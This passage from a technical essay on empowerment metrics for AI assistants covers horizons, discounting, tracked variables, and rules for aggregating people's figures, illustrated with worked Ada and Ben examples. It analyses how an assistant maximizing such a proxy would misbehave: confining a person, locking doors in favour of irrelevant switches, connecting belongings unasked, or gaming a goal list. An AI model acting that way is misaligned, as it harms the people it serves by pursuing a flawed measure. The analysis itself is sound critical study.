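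For the path version, dividing by the number of steps makes figures with different horizons comparable if a person's options stay the same from step to step. This fails for the final-state version, where Ben would have 1.19 bits per step over five steps and 0.78 over ten, even though looking further ahead doesn't make him weaker. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave their figure in bits per window because they want to compare it with the number of bits needed to identify a person's goal.

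Horizons can also differ between people by accident. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, and it grows faster for people with more actions to choose from. A computer that can check a million sequences can therefore look eight steps ahead for somebody with five actions but only six for somebody with ten. One method in the 2013 review, called impoverished empowerment, reduces the computation by keeping only the few sequences that contribute most and extending those. This makes longer horizons feasible, but the number of sequences to keep becomes another setting to choose.

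### When looking further adds nothing

Final-state empowerment can stop growing as the horizon lengthens, because a person runs out of new places to reach. In the 10-by-10 maze, everybody can reach all 100 cells within 100 steps, so every starting point scores 6.64 bits. At that horizon, a person who needs 90 steps to cross the maze scores the same as one who needs 20. A long horizon can therefore hide differences in speed, just as a short one can hide a locked door that is too far away to reach in the time allowed.

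It can also stop growing because the effects of past actions fade. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, studied linear systems, which follow the equation

$$\dot x = Ax+Bu+G\eta,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the control signal, $\eta$ is Gaussian noise, and the matrices $A$, $B$ and $G$ say how strongly each affects the rate of change. They measured the capacity from the whole control signal to the output at the end of the window, and they fixed the total power of the signal however long the window lasted. With a perfect sensor, the capacity approaches a finite limit as the window grows. They showed this for systems in which every eigenvalue of $A$ is negative, so that disturbances die away, and for systems in which every eigenvalue is positive, so that disturbances grow. If the sensor adds noise that builds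 up over the window, the capacity eventually falls to zero.

The point at which a longer horizon stops increasing empowerment depends on the system's time constant, which is roughly how long the effects of a disturbance last. In simulations of three systems with time constants of 3, 1.3 and 0.6 seconds, Tiomkin and colleagues found that empowerment peaked at a shorter horizon when the time constant was shorter.

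Suppose, for example, that Ada and Ben have identical heaters and equally random draughts, but Ada's room has a time constant $\tau$ of 1 hour and Ben's thick-walled room has one of 8 hours. Here the cap applies to the heater's power at each moment, an alternative that Tiomkin and colleagues mention. The signal-to-noise ratio after a time $T$ is then $R\,\tau\tanh(T/2\tau)$, where $R$ depends on the heater and the draughts. With $R=255$ per hour, a one-hour horizon gives Ada 3.45 bits of control over the temperature and Ben 3.50. Ada's figure levels off at 4.00 bits within a few hours, while Ben's keeps rising toward 5.50. Ben is ahead at every horizon of an hour or more, but his lead grows from almost nothing at one hour to about 1.5 bits at long horizons.

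Tiomkin and colleagues suggest that a characteristic horizon may emerge from the dynamics alone, so the designer would not have to choose one. In a comparison between people, each person would then have a different horizon. The limit also depends on a fixed total effort and on a system that obeys the linear equation. A person can usually exert more effort over a longer period, and savings or a diary can preserve the effects of what she did years ago.

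### Discounting

Discounting replaces a sharp cutoff with a gradual one, so that each further step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before it, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If a person has $e$ bits at every step, the discounted total is

$$e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the total from $10e$ to $100e$. It multiplies every figure, and every lasting gain, by ten.

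A discount inside the logarithm instead shifts a person's figure by a fixed amount for each step of delay. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a rival measure, also in bits, called individual power, based on a person's chances of attaining each goal on a list. They multiply the chance of attaining a goal by $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay, raise the result to a power $\zeta$ (they suggest 2), add up the values for all the goals and take the logarithm. Delaying all of a person's goals by one step therefore changes her figure by $\zeta\log_2\gamma_h$, or about −0.30 bits when $\gamma_h=0.9$ and $\zeta=2$.

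Heitzig and Potham require that their measures rank situations the same way when everybody's chances are discounted alike. This requirement doesn't cover a delay that affects only one person, or different discounts. If Ada needs ten steps to reach goals that Ben reaches in five, her figure is 1.52 bits lower than his at $\gamma_h=0.9$. A ten-step delay lowers a person's figure by 3.04 bits at $\gamma_h=0.9$ but by only 0.29 at $\gamma_h=0.99$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow $\gamma_h=1$, which means no discount, because their window is finite and the formula works without discounting.

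### Horizons set by life expectancy

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe another way to combine power over time, which starts by working out a lifetime figure for each person. With two of its parameters (aversion to uneven power over time and aversion to uncertainty) set to 1, the formula is

$$L_h=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma_{rh}^{\,k}\,2^{-I_h(k)},$$

where $I_h(k)$ is the person's power $k$ steps from now and $\gamma_{rh}$ is the weight of her future power relative to her present power. They write that this weight "could be informed by h's life expectancy". They don't adopt the approach, for reasons they call pragmatic. Their main proposal combines people at each moment first, which gives a figure for the power of everyone alive now.

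Suppose a young person expects to live 50 more years, an old person 10 and an ill person 2. If $\gamma_{rh}$ is the chance of surviving each year, the expected number of years is $1/(1-\gamma_{rh})$, so $\gamma_{rh}$ is 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5 respectively. The table compares the lifetime figure with path and final-state figures that use the expected number of years as the horizon, with one step per year.

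| Bits | Young, 50 years | Old, 10 years | Ill, 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path, 2 bits a year | 100 | 20 | 4 |
| Gain from 1 extra bit a year | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Final state, one move a year on an open grid | 12.32 | 7.79 | 3.70 |
| Gain from moving twice as often | 1.99 | 1.93 | 1.66 |
| Lifetime figure at a constant 6 bits | 0.36 | 2.68 | 5.00 |
| Gain from 1 extra bit for life | 1 | 1 | 1 |

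Under the path version, the same aid adds 25 times as many bits for the young person as for the ill one, so an AI that adds up gains would help the young person first. Under the final-state version, their gains are nearly equal. With power held constant at $I$ bits, the lifetime figure equals $I+\log_2(1-\gamma_{rh})$, so the person with the longest life ahead has the lowest figure. A diagnosis that cut somebody's life expectancy from 50 years to 2 would raise her figure by 4.64 bits, though she could do nothing new. This happens because the formula sums terms that get larger as a person has less power, and every additional year adds another term. Help that lasts only one year adds 0.42 bits to the ill person's figure, 0.07 to the old person's and 0.01 to the young person's.

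These results are a good reason to give everybody the same horizon. A personal horizon would depend on life expectancy, which is an estimate about a group, and an error in it would distort a person's figure in every situation. Poor and disabled people often have shorter life expectancies, so under the path version, a personal horizon would make whatever an assistant could do for them count for less because of a disadvantage they already have.

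But a common horizon can't be neutral between people whose choices take effect at different speeds. A five-minute horizon captures most of what a typist does at work but almost nothing of what a forester does. A common horizon doesn't remove the effect of life expectancy either. Suppose each of the three people would have 64 distinguishable outcomes, or 6 bits, if they survived to the end of the horizon, and that if they died first, the reading would be the same whatever they had done. If their actions don't affect their survival, the capacity is 6 bits times the chance of surviving. Over ten years, the young person has 4.90 bits, the old person 2.09 and the ill person almost none. The chance of survival is again a scale factor, even though everyone has the same horizon. Over one week, even the ill person has 5.92 bits, but a week leaves out most of what any of them might be planning.

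## Which variables the model tracks

Ada's figure can be far higher than Ben's, even with the same grid and horizon, if the model records more about her. So far the assistant has mostly tracked where each person is. Suppose it also tracks a text field on Ada's tablet, which holds 1,000 characters drawn from 32 symbols, and she has time to fill it within the horizon. At 5 bits per character, the field adds 5,000 bits to the 6 bits from her room. Ben has the same tablet, but the assistant doesn't track the text on it, so his figure stays at 6 bits.

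Ada's room now barely affects her empowerment figure. Confining her to a single square would lower it by 6 bits, while making a text field two characters longer would raise it by 10. An assistant that aimed only to raise her figure would accept confining her in exchange for the two characters.

### Why bits add up

Without noise, the reason is that combinations multiply. Ada can pair any of her 64 squares with any of the $32^{1000}$ texts, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The same holds with noise if each part of her action affects only its own variable and the random errors are independent. Let $A_1$ affect only $S_1$, and $A_2$ only $S_2$. Then

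$$I(A_1,A_2;S_1,S_2)=H(S_1,S_2)-H(S_1\mid A_1)-H(S_2\mid A_2)\le I(A_1;S_1)+I(A_2;S_2),$$

because two variables together never have more entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. The two sides are equal when she chooses $A_1$ and $A_2$ independently, so the capacities add.

A variable that is fully determined by another adds no bits. If Ada always carries her phone in her pocket, recording its location as well as hers leaves her at 6 bits. For the bits from two variables to add up in full, she also needs time to change both. If she can either walk to one of 64 squares or turn a dial to one of 64 positions, but can't do both, she has 127 outcomes, or 6.99 bits, instead of 12. Lack of time wouldn't fix the comparison with Ben, though, because the text field gives her 5,000 bits without her leaving her chair.

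Klyubin and colleagues showed a small version of this effect in their 2005 work on empowerment. They put a box in the middle of an open grid and calculated five-step empowerment for agents that could or couldn't push it, and could or couldn't perceive it. An agent that could push the box without perceiving it had the same empowerment everywhere, as if there were no box. When the sensor also recorded the box's position, empowerment was higher near the box, although the agent could do nothing new. When the agent couldn't push the box, the box only blocked its movement, and perceiving it made no difference.

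In two steps, an agent right beside the box can end up in any of 13 cells, which is 3.70 bits. For three of those cells, the box can be in either of two places, depending on the agent's route. For example, an agent that steps into the box's cell and back pushes the box one cell along, whereas an agent that stands still leaves it where it was. Counting the box's position too gives 16 outcomes, or 4 bits.

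Every movable object adds bits in this way. Suppose Ada has ten cups and enough time to put each one on any of her 64 squares, with no limit on cups per square. She gains 60 bits if the model tells the cups apart and about 39 if it treats them as interchangeable. Multiplying her floor space by a thousand would add only about 10 bits. A model that tracks household objects will therefore give a high figure to someone with a full cupboard in a small flat.

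### A scale factor on gains

Suppose a person can choose among $r_i$ settings of each of $d$ independent variables. Her empowerment is $\sum_i\log_2 r_i$. If her reach doubles in every variable, it becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log_2(2r_i)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log_2 r_i,$$

so she gains $d$ bits. More generally, multiplying her reach by $c$ in every variable adds $d\log_2 c$ bits. The number of tracked dimensions is then a scale factor on her gains.

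For example, Ada and Ben each have a joystick that moves a chair along and across the room and controls the lamp, the heating, the radio and the blinds. The joystick can reliably select 8 settings for each of these six variables. The assistant tracks all six for Ada, which gives her 18 bits, but only the chair's two directions for Ben, which gives him 6. The table shows how much three improvements would add to each person's total.

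| Improvement | Ada, six variables | Ben, two variables |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier joystick, twice as many settings of everything | 6 bits | 2 bits |
| Second room, twice the distance in one direction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Repair of blinds stuck in one position | 3 bits | 0 bits |

The extra variables multiply Ada's gain only when an improvement affects all of them. They make no difference to her gain from the second room, which changes a variable the assistant tracks for both people. The repaired blinds help both people equally, but the assistant measures no gain for Ben.

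Dividing each person's figure by the number of tracked variables doesn't fix this. The joystick would then be worth 1 bit per variable to both people, but the same second room would be worth 0.17 to Ada and 0.5 to Ben.

### A board of switches that helps with nothing

Extra variables can also mislead an assistant that serves only one person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with a simple imaginary environment. A person stands in a hub with doors to $N$ rooms and wants to be in one of them, but the robot helping her doesn't know which. There are also $m$ on-off switches, which are irrelevant to all her goals. At each of $T$ steps, she can try to enter a room, flip one switch or wait, and once she enters a room she stays there. The robot can either open the doors and freeze the switches, or lock the doors and free the switches.

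Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count her distinguishable paths in an example with 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 steps. With the switches free, she can flip any one of the seven switches or leave them all alone, so she has eight distinguishable options at each step. (Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting.) The state shows every flip, so she has $8^3=512$ paths, or 9 bits. With the doors open, she can enter any of the 4 rooms at any of the 3 steps, or stay in the hub throughout, which gives 13 paths, or about 3.70 bits.

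A robot that maximizes her empowerment therefore locks the doors and frees the switches, so she cannot reach the room she wants, whichever it is. With the doors open, she would be certain to reach it in one step. At best, she could use the switches to signal which room she wanted, which takes only 2 bits with four rooms.

For any numbers of rooms, switches and steps, the two figures are

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{switches}}=T\log_2(m+1),\qquad \mathfrak{E}_{\text{doors}}=\log_2(NT+1).$$

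The gap grows without limit as the horizon lengthens, because the bits from the switches grow in proportion to the horizon and the bits from the doors grow only with its logarithm. With 100 steps, the switches give 300 bits and the doors 8.6. Adding switches also widens the gap. With 1,023 switches and three steps, the switches give 30 bits and the doors still give 3.70. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the switches give more bits at every horizon if there are more switches than rooms. By the same formulas, even a single switch gives more bits than four rooms from five steps onward, with 32 paths against 21 at five steps.

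Part of the gap comes from counting whole paths. If the model tracks only the final state, the 7 switches have 64 possible arrangements after three steps, or 6 bits, and the doors lead to five possible final positions, or 2.32 bits. With a longer horizon, the switches level off at 7 bits. But the robot still makes the wrong choice, and adding switches still widens the gap without limit.

The proposition concerns one person, but it also matters when an assistant tracks two people in different detail. Suppose Ada and Ben are each in their own copy of this building, with the doors locked and the switches frozen, so both have zero bits. The assistant's model records the switches for Ada but not for Ben. If the assistant can do only one thing and aims to raise the total as much as possible, it frees Ada's switches, which adds 9 bits, because opening either person's doors would add only 3.70. Neither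 person can then enter a room, and Ada doesn't benefit from having her switches freed.

If the assistant can do one thing for each person, it frees Ada's switches and opens Ben's doors, because its model gives Ben's switches no value. Ben is better off because the assistant knows less about his surroundings. Under a rule that adds up gains, tracking a person's surroundings in more detail draws more help to that person, but it can also lead the assistant to give the wrong kind of help.

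### The sensor matrix

In most work on empowerment, the tracked variables are part of the description of the simulated world. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make them an explicit setting for each agent. They write an agent's state as a column of numbers $X$, such as an angle and a speed, and multiply it by a sensor matrix $C$ to get what counts:

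$$Y=CX.$$

Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to $Y$. If the state consists of an angle and a speed, the matrix $(1\;\;0)$ keeps only the angle, and the identity matrix keeps both. Each agent has its own matrix, so a designer can track different variables for different agents.

The number of rows in $C$ limits how many independent directions can add to an agent's influence. Suppose a person controls three features of her state separately and equally well, with noise of variance 1 on each and a total effort of 300. Under the Gaussian formula for several directions, a matrix that keeps one feature gives her 4.1 bits, and one that keeps all three gives her 10.0. Doubling the strength of her actions adds 1.0 bit with one row and 3.0 with three. The size of the entries matters too. Because the noise enters after the multiplication, replacing $(1\;\;0)$ with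 $(2\;\;0)$ has the same effect as halving the typical error, so a designer who meant only to select a variable could accidentally give it extra weight.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on two simulated systems. In both, the matrix selects each agent's angle. One system is a pair of pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each agent turns its own hinge and tries to raise its own empowerment, treating the other's actions as noise. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the weaker one back. Agents of similar strength could both get upright. When the right-hand agent instead tried to raise the left-hand agent's empowerment, the left-hand agent got upright in cases where it was too weak to do so alone.

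The other system is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn toward their neighbours' heading. Without control, average empowerment fell as the agents lined up. When each agent also steered to raise its own empowerment, average empowerment stayed much higher and the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. In a flock of 100 where every agent steered to raise a single leader's empowerment, the other agents lined up with one another and the leader travelled against them.

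Shah and colleagues report no runs with a different matrix, so their experiments don't show what effect changing it would have. They argue that the choice matters, and they contrast their flock with an earlier simulation by Charlesworth and Turner. The agents in that simulation saw their neighbours through a simple retina and tried to keep as many different future views open as possible, and they flocked and lined up. But the earlier simulation also had a different objective and way of choosing actions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect. Shah and colleagues expect different sensors to produce different group patterns, and they leave the test to future work.

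All the agents in each of these systems had the same kind of sensor, so a difference in empowerment between two pendulums came from their strength and situation. An assistant in real homes wouldn't have that safeguard unless someone built it in.

### Who is tracked in more detail

An assistant can track only the variables it can observe, and connected devices are the easiest to observe. If Ada's lamp, heating, door locks and documents are all online, each can become a variable in the assistant's model of her. Ben opens his windows by hand and writes in a paper notebook, so an assistant that computes his empowerment from its own records leaves both out.

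Heavy users of connected devices would probably get higher figures, but none of the empowerment studies described so far measures this. A large amount of data about a person doesn't guarantee a high figure. A care-home resident may have a bed sensor, a fall detector and a heart monitor that produce readings all day, but she can deliberately change few of those readings. A week of lamp settings from Ada's house contains much less data but reflects more control. To find out who benefits, researchers would have to count the recorded variables that respond to each person's choices.

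Missing records are also ambiguous. If Ben's model contains no lamp, he may have no lamp and need one, or he may already have an ordinary lamp that the assistant can't observe. The calculation treats the two cases alike, so an assistant could raise Ben's figure by 3 bits by replacing his ordinary eight-setting lamp with a connected one that does the same thing. An assistant following a rule to raise the total would have a reason to connect everything people own, whether or not they wanted it to.

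### Tracking only what people care about

One reply is that a model should track only the variables that people care about. People's goals are coarse, which supports part of this reply. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also show that a person who pursues one of $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of her channel, however large its capacity. For a thousand goals, that is just under 10 bits. In the building with the switches, if a sensor records only which room she ends up in, the switches count for zero bits and the doors for 2.32, so the robot opens the doors.

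The same approach gives a manageable number for Ada's text field. Nearly all of the $32^{1000}$ possible texts are gibberish. If all that matters to her is which of 1,024 messages she writes, the field gives her 10 bits of empowerment instead of 5,000. But somebody has to decide which differences matter, and a poet would choose very differently from someone filling in a delivery form.

Choosing variables that people care about requires an AI to know less than learning what people want. The assistant has to know that Ada cares about the temperature of her room, but not that she likes it at 19 degrees. That is still more than empowerment was meant to require, since much of the measure's appeal is that an assistant can use it without working out anybody's goals. The assistant also has to allow for things that a person hasn't wanted yet. If Ben has never played an instrument, a model built from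 his past behaviour will leave out the piano in the hall, and the assistant will measure no loss in his empowerment when somebody locks the lid.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-based figures depend on the list of candidate goals, and they don't consider goals outside it. They also warn that a robot that maximizes a measure of goal attainment can game the choice of list, a problem they take up in a separate manuscript. The robot therefore shouldn't choose the list itself.

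Separate lists would bring back the inequality between Ada and Ben. If the assistant learns what each of them cares about from its records, it will find more goals for Ada. With 64 goals on her list and 8 on his, all attainable and distinct, she has 6 bits and he has 3. A single list for both avoids that gap, but it must include or exclude the piano for everyone. If the piano is included, people who will never play can get bits for it, and if it is excluded, the measure misses a loss for people who do play.

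## How modeling choices become weights between people

An assistant that serves both Ada and Ben needs an aggregation rule, a formula that combines their figures into the quantity it tries to raise. The choice of grid, horizon and tracked variables can shift a person's figure by a constant or multiply it by a scale factor. Whether this changes what the assistant does depends on the aggregation rule. When the assistant's behavior does change, the modeling choice creates an implicit weight, meaning that one person's gain counts for more than another's although nobody decided that it should.

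### Four aggregation rules

Write $E_i$ for person $i$'s bits. The assistant could try to raise any of these:

- The sum of bits, $\sum_i E_i$, in which one more bit counts the same whoever gets it.
- The lowest figure, $\min_i E_i$, so that the worst-off person comes first. If two options leave the lowest figure the same, the assistant compares the next lowest. Economists call this version leximin.
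- The product of bits, $\prod_i E_i$, also known as the Nash rule. Gains count in proportion to what a person already has, so going from 2 bits to 3 is as good as going from 4 to 6.
- The rule that Heitzig and Potham propose, $P=-\log_2\sum_i 2^{-\xi I_i}$, where $I_i$ is a person's bits and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) sets how strongly the rule resists inequality. Each person's term $2^{-\xi I_i}$ shrinks as she gains power, so raising $P$ means making the total of these terms small.

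The sum ignores how the bits are spread between people. Endriss (2018), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, points out that a sum ranks 101 units for one person and none for another above 50 units each. An assistant that maximizes the sum would leave Ada with 13 bits and Ben with none rather than give them 6 each.

$P$ ranks options almost as the sum does when $\xi$ is close to zero, and almost as the worst-off rule does when $\xi$ is very large. Heitzig and Potham apply it to individual power, their measure based on attainable goals, rather than to empowerment. If a person can reach any of $k$ outcomes with certainty and each outcome is one possible goal, both measures give $\log_2 k$ bits, so the same examples work for both.

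### The same two jobs under each rule

In the cluttered rooms, Ada has 2 bits and Ben has 4, and the assistant has time either to raise Ada to 3 or to raise Ben to 6. Suppose the assistant instead uses half-metre squares for Ada alone, which adds 2 bits to her figure. Or suppose it triples her figure, for example by using a horizon three times as long with a measure that counts whole paths. The table shows whom the assistant helps in each case, with $\xi=1$ for $P$.

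| | Same model for both | Finer grid for Ada | Ada's figure tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures, Ada and Ben | 2 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Ada's figure if helped | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Sum | Ben | Ben | Ada |
| Worst-off first | Ada | Ben | Ben |
| Product | Either | Ben | Either |
| $P$ | Ada | Ben | Ben |

The rooms are the same in every column. Using the finer grid doesn't change who gets the job under the sum, but it moves the job to Ben under the other three rules. Tripling Ada's figure doesn't change who gets the job under the product, but she gains it under the sum and loses it under the worst-off rule and $P$.

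### A longer horizon for one person

Suppose Ada and Ben each choose among 4 options at every step, and an assistant measures their empowerment by counting whole paths. It looks 10 steps ahead for Ada and 5 for Ben, so she has 20 bits and he has 10. It can give one of them an upgrade that doubles their options per step. The upgrade would add 10 bits for Ada and 5 for Ben, so an assistant that maximizes their total gives it to Ada. Ben's upgrade would have to quadruple his options to tie with hers. The assistant looks twice as far ahead for Ada, which gives her twice Ben's weight.

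The assistant is indifferent under the product, because $30\times10$ and $20\times15$ are both 300. Ben gets the upgrade under the worst-off rule and under $P$ with $\xi=1$. Under $P$, the upgrade would cut Ben's term from $2^{-10}$ to $2^{-15}$ or Ada's from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-30}$, so upgrading Ben reduces the total about 990 times as much. Ada's horizon doubles her weight under the sum but divides it by nearly a thousand under $P$.

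### A finer grid for one person

Suppose Ada and Ben are again in identical uncluttered rooms, but hers is modelled in half-metre squares and his in one-metre squares. She has 8 bits and he has 6. With $\xi=1$, her term in $P$ is $1/256$ and his is $4/256$. One more bit halves a person's term, so it would remove $0.5/256$ from the total for Ada and $2/256$ for Ben. A bit for Ben therefore counts four times as much as a bit for Ada. If Heitzig and Potham's parameters for time and uncertainty are also 1, the assistant would be indifferent between a certain bit for Ada and a one-in-four chance of a bit for Ben.

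The factor of four is the number of Ada's squares that fit into one of Ben's. With ten-centimetre squares for Ada, it would be 100. If the assistant tracked the text on her tablet, which adds 5,000 bits, her weight would fall by a factor of $2^{5000}$, and changes to her room would never affect a decision that also involved Ben.

The grid can also distort how the assistant divides something between them. Suppose it can move a partition to divide 128 square metres of floor. Ada's grid has four outcomes per square metre and Ben's has one.

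| Rule | Ada's floor | Ben's floor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 64 m² | 64 m² |
| Product | 56 m² | 72 m² |
| $P$ with $\xi=1$ | 43 m² | 85 m² |
| Worst-off first | 26 m² | 102 m² |

For $P$, Ben's share is $4^{\xi/(1+\xi)}$ times Ada's. This ratio is 2 at $\xi=1$ and about 2.5 at $\xi=2$, and it approaches 4, the worst-off rule's answer, as $\xi$ grows. An assistant that cares more about equality divides the floor more unequally because it is equalizing Ada's and Ben's figures rather than their shares of the floor.

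### Deriving the weights

Suppose a single model applied to everyone would assign $x_i$ bits to person $i$, and the assistant's model gives $E_i=a_ix_i+b_i$, with a scale factor $a_i$ and a shift $b_i$. A person's weight is the rate at which the aggregate rises with $x_i$. Only the ratios between people's weights matter, so the table leaves out factors that are the same for everyone.

| Rule | Weight of person $i$ |
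|---|---|
| Sum | $a_i$ |
| Worst-off first | $a_i$ for whoever has the lowest figure, 0 for everyone else |
| Product | $a_i/(a_ix_i+b_i)$ |
| $P$ | $a_i\,2^{-\xi(a_ix_i+b_i)}$ |

The sum's weight depends fully on the scale factor $a_i$ but not on the shift $b_i$. In the product, $a_i$ cancels when there is no shift, leaving a weight of $1/x_i$. A positive shift makes a person appear better off, which lowers her weight. Shifts and scale factors can both affect the worst-off rule, because either can change who appears to have least.

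Under $P$, adding $b$ bits to a person's figure multiplies her weight by $2^{-\xi b}$. Increasing the scale factor on her figure magnifies her gains, which raises her weight, but also makes her look more powerful, which lowers it. At $\xi=1$, a small increase in the scale factor raises the weight of anyone whose figure is below about 1.44 bits and lowers the weight of anyone above that.

So more detailed modeling can raise a person's weight under one rule and lower it under another. Extra variables can get Ada more help under the sum, but they usually get her less under $P$. These formulas also assume that the model's effect is exactly a shift or a scale factor. The handrails added 2 bits for Ada and none for Ben, which is neither, so that kind of error can affect every rule in the table.

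### What economists learned about comparing people

Economists had the same difficulty with utility, the number that represents how good an option is for a person. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem applies to planners who cannot compare one person's utility with another's. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, restate the result: if such a planner respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two options using only people's utilities for those two, one person must get "all the weight". Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way out is to let the planner use more information, including comparisons between people.

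From 1970 onwards, Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts and others worked out which rules a planner can use under each kind of comparison between people. They specify which changes to people's figures carry no information, then require the planner's ranking to stay the same under every such change. Each specification defines a comparability class.

D'Aspremont and Gevers show that the class can determine the rule. If each person's figures can have their own shift but must share a unit, gains are comparable and levels are not. The sum is then the only rule that satisfies unanimity, the condition on pairs of options, and anonymity (swapping people's positions changes nothing). If instead levels are comparable and gains are not, the planner may relabel the figures in any way that keeps their order, provided she relabels everyone's in the same way. Leximin is then the only rule left, once we also require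 that people unaffected by a decision have no say in it and exclude a mirror-image rule that always favours the best-off.

That result does not include the product. D'Aspremont and Gevers considered figures whose unit varies from person to person, but they also let the shared zero point move, and they proved that this leaves nothing comparable. Zero bits of empowerment always means no influence, so bits have a fixed zero and the product makes sense for them. However, if one person is stuck at zero, the product is zero whatever the assistant does for the others.

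Some AI researchers choose the product because rescaling one person's numbers doesn't change how it ranks the options. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), which is about training a model on feedback from several groups of people, uses the product as its main example so that a group with larger numbers can't dominate. Within one standard family of rules, the product is the only one unaffected by each person's scale, and the sum is the only one unaffected by where each person's zero is set. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) illustrates the difference with the price of anarchy, a game theory measure of how much a group loses when everybody acts for themselves. Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the price of anarchy if the sum measures the group's welfare, but not if the product does.

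One version of the product is also unaffected by shifts. The assistant subtracts a baseline from each person's figure, which cancels any constant added to it, and then multiplies the gains. Suppose it has 12 hours to divide, and each hour adds 1 bit to Ben's figure and 2 bits to Ada's because of her longer horizon. The product of gains is largest at 6 hours each, whatever the two scale factors and shifts are. But this method discards all information about who started with less. It also can't rank the two jobs in the cluttered rooms, since either job leaves one person with no gain and makes the product zero. And the choice between two options depends on a third, the baseline, which the condition on pairs of options forbids.

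The classes also depend on whether a person's figure is the number of bits or the number of outcomes. A shift in bits is a scale factor in outcomes, so adding 2 bits multiplies the outcomes by four. The sum of bits is the logarithm of the product of everybody's outcome counts. In terms of outcomes it is therefore a Nash rule, and multiplying one person's count by a constant doesn't change how it ranks options. This covers errors that multiply the count, such as a finer grid over the same reachable floor. It doesn't cover a longer horizon, which raises the count to a power and so multiplies the person's bits.

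$P$ needs more information than any of these classes provides. In the fullest class that d'Aspremont and Gevers describe, both levels and gains are comparable, but the planner can still change the common unit, and that can change $P$'s ranking. With $\xi=1$, $P$ ranks 2 bits each for Ada and Ben above 1 bit for Ada and 5 for Ben. The ranking reverses if a programmer converts all the figures to nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats) without also converting $\xi$.

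A designer who knows the class knows which rules are permissible, but not whether Ada's figures and Ben's belong to it. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, say that earlier work left this question open and assumed comparability from outside. Under the test they propose, people's utilities are comparable if some operation on the world, defined without reference to anybody's preferences, raises every person's utility by the same amount. Adding a given quantity of one good is a simple example. They prove that when the test succeeds and the planner meets Arrow's other conditions, she must use the sum.

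Their theorem is about smooth utility functions, but the idea is useful for bits. Doubling the clear floor adds 1 bit to both Ada's figure and Ben's, even on different grids, so it could define a common unit. Doubling the choices per step could not, because it adds 10 bits for Ada and 5 for Ben. In the joystick example, a designer who took the second room as the standard would call the figures comparable, because it added the same for both people, but one who took the steadier joystick would not. Caradonna and Raines find a related ambiguity. Several common units can be available for the same preferences, and the sum can favour different options depending on the unit, so choosing a unit takes a further economic or moral judgment.

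Even perfect comparability would not settle which rule to use. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that when both levels and differences are comparable, the feasible rules must still be insensitive to a range of questions about distribution.

### The axioms behind P

Heitzig and Potham derive $P$ from a list of axioms. Some are familiar. $P$ depends only on people's individual figures, rises whenever anyone's figure rises, and compares two situations without regard to a person whose figure is the same in both. Adding an all-powerful person leaves $P$ unchanged. Together with anonymity, these axioms force the form

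$$P=F\Big(\sum_h f(I_h)\Big),$$

so each person contributes a separate term.

Delay invariance requires that a common discount, which shifts everybody's figure equally, not change the ranking. Adding this requirement leaves only three forms of $f$, apart from constants: $2^{\xi I}$, which favours people who already have most; $I$, which gives the sum of bits; and $-2^{-\xi I}$, which gives $P$.

Either of two further axioms selects $-2^{-\xi I}$. Under the Pigou–Dalton axiom, moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't reverse their order. Under the limited trade-off axiom, some losses to one person are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them. A last axiom, that a lone person's power across two unrelated parts of life is the sum of their power in each, makes $F$ a logarithm.

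A Pigou–Dalton transfer of bits can change the total number of options. Taking a bit from someone with 8 and giving it to someone with 2 changes their outcomes from 256 and 4 to 128 and 8. The axiom counts this as an improvement although the total falls by 124, and a person can reasonably accept that. But it also approves of taking a bit from Ada, who has 8, and giving it to Ben, who has 6, when both can reach 64 square metres and differ only in the grids used to model them. Each then has 7 bits, which means 32 square metres for Ada and 128 for Ben, so a transfer meant to reduce inequality has created it.

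Suppose that $k+1$ people have 1 bit each, so their terms add up to $(k+1)2^{-\xi}$. If one of them drops to zero bits, her term alone becomes 1, and the others' terms can shrink towards zero but never reach it. So if $(k+1)2^{-\xi}\le1$, or equivalently $k\le2^{\xi}-1$, nothing the assistant does for the other $k$ people can make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, choose $\xi=1$ because it is enough to protect a person's last binary choice against any gain by one other person. They connect this to minimal individual rights, and in the later paper they concede that such strong inequality aversion might seem extreme.

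Protecting the last bit against more people takes a larger $\xi$. It is 2 for three others and about 20 for a million. But a larger $\xi$ also magnifies modeling errors. Ada's finer grid divides her weight by four at $\xi=1$, and by $4^{20}$, about a trillion, at $\xi=20$.

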